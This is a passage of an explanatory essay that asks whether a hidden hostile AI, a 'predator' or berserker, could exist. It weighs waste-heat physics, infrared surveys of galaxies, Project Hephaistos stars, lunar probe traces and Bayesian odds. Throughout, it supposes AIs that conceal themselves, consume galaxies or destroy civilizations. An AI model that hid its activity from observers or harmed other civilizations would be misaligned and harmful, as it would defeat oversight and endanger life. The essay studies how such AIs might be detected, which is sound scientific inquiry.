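| 100 | 29 | 15 | 11 |
| 30 | 97 | 170 | 1,400 |
| 10 | 290 | 1,550 | 110,000 |
| 3 | 970 | 30,000 | 44 million |

At 30 kelvin, the radiator would need more material than all the planets contain, which is about 450 Earth masses. Making it a hundred times thinner would reduce its mass to 14 Earths, but would not help much at 3 kelvin. The values in the last row are especially large because space is at 2.7 kelvin, and a radiator barely warmer than its surroundings absorbs almost as much energy as it emits.

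Faint stars make this easier. *Dyson spheres on H-R diagram* (2026) finds that the largest complete spheres around white dwarfs and red dwarfs would emit mainly in the middle and far infrared. Around a white dwarf with a thousandth of the Sun's output, the radius in every row would be about 32 times smaller, so a sphere at 30 kelvin would be only slightly larger than Jupiter's orbit.

An AI might also choose a cold radiator to save energy, even if it had no reason to hide. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to temperature, so an ideal computer at 30 kelvin could erase ten times as many bits per joule as one at 300 kelvin. An AI computing digits of pi could therefore be hard to see just because it is efficient.

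Sending the heat in a chosen direction has its own drawbacks. A flat panel with insulation on one side radiates into only half the sky, but it needs twice the area to lose the same heat at the same temperature. The AI also has to know where the observers are. If it fears civilizations in every direction, no half of the sky is safe. It could aim its heat out of the Galaxy's disc, where few stars lie in the way, but astronomers in other galaxies might then see it. Curtis and colleagues assume that the swarms in a galaxy face in random directions, which is reasonable unless somebody has chosen those directions deliberately.

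These limits matter for a machine that uses much of a star's light, but they hardly matter for a few guards. A dark asteroid one kilometre across in the middle of the asteroid belt absorbs about 130 million watts of sunlight. A machine inside it that used one million watts would warm the surface by about a third of a degree. Jupiter already gives off about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of its own heat. If a machine in its atmosphere used as much power as all of humanity, about 20 trillion watts, it would add about one part in 25,000 to that heat. A predator could therefore stay hidden without breaking any physical law, but only if it did little while hiding.

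### Looking for waste heat in other galaxies

The obvious test for a machine that consumes everything is to look for galaxies with too much infrared light. But dust, like a swarm of collectors, absorbs starlight and gives the energy back as infrared. According to Curtis and colleagues, a 2015 search by Roger Griffith and others covered about 100,000 objects seen by the infrared satellite WISE, but it relied on colours alone. Dusty galaxies can have the same colours as galaxies full of machines, so the search could exclude only swarms that captured at least 50 to 80 per cent of the starlight.

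Curtis and colleagues instead modelled the stars, dust and central black hole of each of 129 nearby galaxies together, using brightness measurements in 24 bands from the ultraviolet to the middle infrared. A swarm should add as much energy in the infrared as it removes from the starlight, and they used the model to check for both changes. To find out how much waste heat they could detect, they also added artificial signals to the measurements, at 11 levels from zero to 50 per cent of the starlight. They counted a detection only if adding a swarm to the model improved the fit enough to justify the two extra parameters.

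In old elliptical galaxies, which have little dust, the method found half of the artificial swarms at 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight. In spiral galaxies, it found half only at about 20 per cent. No swarm was needed to explain any of the real measurements. For 29 elliptical and similar galaxies without a dominant active black hole, the typical upper limit on a swarm was 0.3 per cent of the starlight.

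If *N* is the number of galaxies in which the method would have found a swarm of a given size, finding none means, at 95 per cent confidence, that the share of galaxies with such swarms is below

*f* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*N*</sup>.

For swarms that capture a quarter of the starlight, *N* was 112, so fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have such a swarm. For swarms that capture 10 per cent, *N* was 28 and the limit is 10.1 per cent. For swarms that capture 5 per cent, the limit is 14.6 per cent.

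This counts against AIs that consume everything and against those that hide until they are ready. If these AIs hide for only 100 million years out of 5 billion, nearly all of them should be visible, so the share of galaxies that ever produced one is also below about 2.7 per cent. If they hide for 4 billion years, only a fifth should be visible, and the limit weakens to 13 per cent. Both figures assume that every AI that stops hiding captures at least a quarter of its galaxy's light and that the 129 galaxies are typical. The survey puts no limit on predators that never stop hiding. Even a limit of 0.3 per cent of a galaxy's light would allow an AI to use as much light as 300 million average stars in a galaxy of 100 billion.

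The survey also misses cold swarms, as its limits apply only to those warmer than 100 kelvin. Below about 25 kelvin, a swarm gives off its heat outside every band that Curtis and colleagues used, and its dimming looks the same as a galaxy with fewer stars. They call such swarms "unfalsifiable" with their data. But a cold swarm doesn't reduce the mass of the stars inside it, so astronomers could estimate a galaxy's mass from its light and compare that with an estimate from the motions within it. Curtis and colleagues suggest this comparison as an inexpensive first check, although dark matter complicates it.

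In 2016, the astronomer Brian Lacki searched for whole galaxies behind screens only slightly warmer than space itself. Curtis and colleagues report that he found none in a catalogue from the Planck satellite. The result covers about 3 million galaxies and extends to some 2.3 billion light years for galaxies like ours, but it applies only to completely enclosed galaxies. Lacki later pointed out that a civilization might enclose only the faint stars, which are far more numerous and longer-lived than bright ones. Since the bright stars supply most of a galaxy's light, an AI could enclose most of the stars this way and most of the light would still be visible.

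In 2026, B.-L. Huang and others used about 20,000 nearby galaxies to set tighter limits of 1.7 to 2.9 per cent, for temperatures from 150 to 600 kelvin. These limits are less informative than they look. Curtis and colleagues object that the method divides a typical infrared output by the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way, instead of by each galaxy's own starlight. The method also leaves out galaxies with unusually strong infrared light, which is where a consuming AI would be.

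Natural objects can also look like a swarm. The galaxy M77 has a black hole surrounded by warm dust, and Curtis and colleagues' model could explain its infrared light with a swarm capturing 18 per cent of the starlight. When they excluded the centre, the figure fell to 10 per cent, with a wide margin of error. Machines spread across a galaxy should glow wherever there are stars, but this glow came largely from the middle. Light from hydrogen gas provides another check, because dust reddens it and collectors around stars don't. Strong infrared light without this reddening would be much more suspicious.

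### Warm stars in our own neighbourhood

Searching nearby stars is one way to test whether AIs have begun to build in our Galaxy. Project Hephaistos, run by a team at Uppsala University, looks for partial Dyson spheres. In 2024 Matías Suazo and others combined data from three surveys on about 5 million stars and picked out seven red dwarfs, all within about 900 light years, with unexplained infrared light.

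Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, examined these seven stars and three similar ones. In their models, the supposed swarms around the original seven have temperatures of 100 to 275 kelvin and capture about 7 to 17 per cent of the starlight. Young stars often have warm dust around them, but these stars had the sizes and surface gravities of ordinary mature red dwarfs, and their spectra showed no clear sign of youth. Korn and colleagues still had no clear explanation for most of the infrared light.

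The James Webb Space Telescope took images of two of the seven stars in July and September 2025. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) report them in *Project Hephaistos*, another paper from the same programme. Each star has a dusty galaxy almost directly behind it, about one arcsecond away on the sky. WISE, which had recorded the extra light, blurs together everything within about 6 arcseconds at one of the relevant wavelengths and 12 at the other, so it had added the galaxy's light to the star's.

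The other five probably have similar explanations. Zackrisson and colleagues cite work by Tongtian Ren and others, who found that most of the candidates appear to shift position slightly between visible and infrared light, as they would if the infrared came from something beside the star. Several also have radio sources close by, and red dwarfs seldom emit steady radio waves that we can detect.

Coincidences like these are easy to underestimate in a large survey. Circles 1.5 arcseconds in radius around 5 million stars would cover about 2.7 square degrees of sky, so two or three suitable galaxies per square degree would be enough to produce seven false candidates.

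The search can't exclude small swarms. A red dwarf might have 2 per cent of the Sun's output. A swarm that used 1 per cent of that would consume almost 4 billion times as much power as humanity, yet add much less infrared light than the seven candidates showed. The results count against AIs already building large swarms nearby, but hardly against a predator that has only guards at each star.

### Signals that stop and engines that start

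A predator that kills civilizations after they discover radio should sometimes cut a broadcast short. If a new civilization appears every hundred years and the predator kills each one after a century of broadcasting, one broadcast ends every century on average. A receiver that could detect every broadcast would have about a one in ten chance of recording an ending in ten years. Real receivers can detect faint broadcasts from only a small part of the Galaxy, so their chance is far lower.

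If a single alien signal stopped, that would prove little, because the transmitter might have broken or turned away, or its owners might have switched to cables. A pattern would be more convincing, such as several signals stopping one after another, with the silence spreading outward at a tenth of light speed. Astronomers can't look for such a pattern yet because they haven't confirmed any alien signals.

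The predator might also reveal itself when it travels. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* summarizes the engineer Robert Zubrin's estimates of how far away several kinds of starship could be detected. A telescope in line with the exhaust could see an antimatter engine from about 100 light years away. X-rays from a fusion engine could be detected from only about one light year, less than the distance to the nearest star. A ship that brakes by dragging a magnetic field through the gas between stars would emit radio waves detectable from about 1,000 light years. Ships emit these signals only while speeding up or slowing down, which a patient predator whose probes arrived long ago no longer needs to do.

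### Traces in the solar system

If the predator reached every star, the solar system should contain its machines, or should once have contained them, in every version except the one that consumes everything. Ellery expected a self-replicating probe that used local material to leave very little evidence on the asteroids. A replicator has to keep its supply of parts simple, so it should waste almost nothing. It could separate iron, nickel and cobalt by turning them into gases, which would leave no slag heap. Acid treatment of other rocks would produce clays, but similar clays occur naturally, and once heated they look much like the surfaces of common dark asteroids. Digging would leave scars, but many asteroids are already piles of rubble.

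Fuel would be just as hard to trace, because Jupiter's loss would be too small to measure. A starship based on the Daedalus design, with enough fuel to brake at its destination, would need about 760,000 tonnes of helium-3 from Jupiter. That is roughly a trillionth of what Ellery estimates is available in the upper part of the planet's atmosphere.

He thought the Moon was a better place to look, because it has enough gravity for a factory and plenty of useful minerals. In his scenario, a 10-tonne seed factory and its descendants each build two copies every six months, reaching 1.5 million factories in six and a half years. They run on nuclear reactors fuelled by lunar thorium and together need about 3 trillion watts of electricity.

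Such an industry should be conspicuous while it is running. At 30 per cent efficiency, the reactors would produce 10 trillion watts of heat. Spread over the whole Moon, that is about 0.26 watts per square metre, more than 25 times the natural heat flow in the lunar highlands. Scientists have already identified one buried mass of granite from a weaker heat flow than that.

Ellery would look for waste from reactors that have shut down. Splitting atoms that started as thorium produces neodymium-144 and barium-137, so an unnatural ratio of thorium to either could reveal an old reactor. Scientists used similar evidence to discover a natural reactor at Oklo in Gabon, which ran about 1.8 billion years ago. Its uranium contained less than the normal share of the isotope that fuels a reactor.

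Ellery expects the waste to be widespread, but that depends on how long the factories run. They would use almost 4,000 tonnes of thorium a year, and he estimates that the Moon's crust holds about 10 trillion tonnes. A million years of operation would use 0.04 per cent of it. A probe that stayed for a decade and left would produce strange ratios only near its waste, so we would have to sample there to find them. Ellery also accepts that the waste may not lie where the thorium came from.

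The search for objects on the Moon's surface is further along. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed the surface in enough detail to distinguish features half a metre across. A 10-metre machine would span about 20 pixels, and a one-metre machine only two. Researchers have trained programs to pick out unusual objects in the images. In tests on known sites, the programs found Apollo landing hardware and the crash site of the Ranger 6 probe. Such methods also make mistakes. One older test, which assumed that natural landscapes look similar at different scales, classified the "face on Mars" as artificial.

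Ellery concludes that the maps of the Earth and the Moon are good enough to exclude artefacts on their surfaces, although not buried ones. This seems slightly too strong for the Moon, where a one-metre probe could look like a boulder. A bigger limitation is that small impacts bury or destroy objects on the Moon in about 40 to 80 million years on average, and up to 300 million for some materials. If a probe landed at a random moment in the Moon's 4.5 billion years, there is about a 2 per cent chance that it landed in the last 80 million. Finding no artefacts on the surface therefore rules out very few of the times when a predator that has since shut down could have visited. Old objects are even less likely to survive on the Earth, where moving continents and erosion destroy them.

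Working machines need maintenance. Ellery imagines sentinels among the asteroids or in orbits close to the Earth's. Some of the orbits near Earth stay stable for less than a million years without large corrections, and the sentinels might need repairs every few centuries. If they used metals from the Moon, they would need launchers and power stations there, and we see none. He suggests their absence may mean there are no working sentinels. But he notes that a factory system could be rebuilt from its remains in six and a half years, so the sentinels wouldn't need to keep it standing. A sentinel that got its spare parts from asteroids wouldn't need the Moon.

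We couldn't infer a machine's purpose just from finding it. Ellery thinks that visitors who used our resources might have buried a gift in exchange, deep in a metal-rich deposit on the Moon where only a species able to mine there would find it. A predator might put an alarm in the same spot for the same reason. A dead probe would show that somebody had visited, but we would need to recognize a weapon, or find the ruins of its victims, before we could call it a berserker.

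Ivliev argues that our failure to find artefacts is informative even if expansion is quiet, because a single old civilization should have left some nearby. He is right that quiet expansion predicts more artefacts than an empty galaxy does, but the strength of this evidence depends on how likely we were to find them. Ellery cites an argument that space missions have examined only a small part of the solar system closely enough to notice a 10-metre object. Finding no artefacts so far is therefore only weak evidence against machines that hide permanently or until they are ready.

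### What silence does to the odds

Bayes' theorem shows how much each observation should change our minds. In terms of odds, it is

odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if there is a predator / chance of the evidence if the galaxy is empty).

A galaxy is certain to be silent if it is empty or if a perfectly hidden predator kills everyone who makes a noise. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so silence doesn't change the odds of a predator relative to an empty galaxy. If those odds were 1 to 10 before we looked at the sky, they are still 1 to 10 after a century of silence.

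The Earth's survival does change them. In an empty galaxy nobody would have attacked us. Suppose a predator had only a 5 per cent chance of sparing us until now, perhaps because few predators would wait for a trigger as late as advanced AI. The odds become

1/10 × 0.05/1 = 1/200.

The probability of a predator falls from about 9 per cent to 0.5 per cent. This result depends heavily on the assumed 5 per cent chance that a predator would have spared us. If that chance were 50 per cent, the odds of a predator would fall only to 1 to 20, and if it were one in a thousand, they would fall to 1 to 10,000. Anyone who thinks that observation selection effects explain our survival would also use a figure higher than 5 per cent.

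Silence is stronger evidence against a predator if we don't assume that the predator is perfectly hidden. The next table divides the original odds of 1 to 10 equally among the four versions, so each starts with a weight of 2.5 against 100 for an empty galaxy. The chances of a quiet sky are invented. They are low for a predator that shuts down, because it would have to have done so recently, and for one that hides until it is ready, because we would have to be living in the short period before it reveals itself.

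| | Weight before | Chance of a quiet sky | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumes everything | 2.5 | 1% | 0.025 |
| Kills, then shuts down | 2.5 | 10% | 0.25 |
| Hides permanently | 2.5 | 100% | 2.5 |
| Hides until ready | 2.5 | 2% | 0.05 |
| Empty galaxy | 100 | 100% | 100 |

The four predators together now have a weight of about 2.8, so the odds of any predator, which were 1 to 10, are now about 1 to 35. If we apply the same 5 per cent chance of Earth surviving to all four, the odds fall to about 1 to 700.

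Silence hasn't changed the odds of a permanently hidden predator relative to an empty galaxy. Its share of the total probability given to predators has risen from a quarter to almost nine-tenths only because silence made the other kinds less likely.

A weak search that finds nothing barely lowers the odds that a hidden machine exists. If searches of the solar system so far had a 2 per cent chance of finding a machine that was there, their failure multiplies the odds by 0.98, which turns 1 to 200 into 1 to 204. If a search with a 90 per cent chance failed, the odds would fall from 1 to 200 to 1 to 2,000.

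### Testing a predator that predicts nothing

No search could detect a predator that stays perfectly hidden, just as none could detect Gato-Rivera's camouflaged planets. Any belief in such a predator has to come from other arguments, such as those about how often life arises, how AIs behave and whether anyone can build a lasting replicator.

Observations can still affect those arguments. Suppose half the weight we give to an empty galaxy rests on life almost never starting, and the other half on life being common but almost never producing technology. If astronomers found life on many nearby planets, that would eliminate the first half and double the odds of a predator from 1:200 to 1:100. The discovery would raise the probability of every explanation in which life is common by the same factor, so it wouldn't be direct evidence of a predator. Proof that a replicator can't copy its own electronics,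 or can't last for millions of years, would lower the odds of a predator and of every other kind of probe.

Perfect concealment is also unrealistic, because a predator that can respond to us has to collect information, maintain its machines and store enough energy for an attack. The Voyager spacecraft run on a few hundred watts, so a dormant sentinel might need very little power, but it would need some. Better instruments can therefore keep lowering the upper limit on a hidden predator's activity, even if that limit never reaches zero. Curtis and colleagues plan to extend their method to about 10 million galaxies, and a proposed space telescope called PRIMA would measure the far infrared, where colder swarms emit more of their heat. Mining on the Moon might also uncover reactor waste or buried machinery, even if nobody was looking for it.

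These tests are useful only if supporters of the predator hypothesis say beforehand what the predator does. They might claim, for example, that guards at every star use no more than a billion watts each. This is hard to test, but someone could in principle find guards that use more. If they instead claim that the predator uses little enough energy to stay hidden, the claim can't fail, because they can lower the figure after every unsuccessful search.

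A predator of this kind could still exist even though we cannot test for it. Either a discovery or an attack would confirm its existence, but an attack would come too late for the knowledge to help us.
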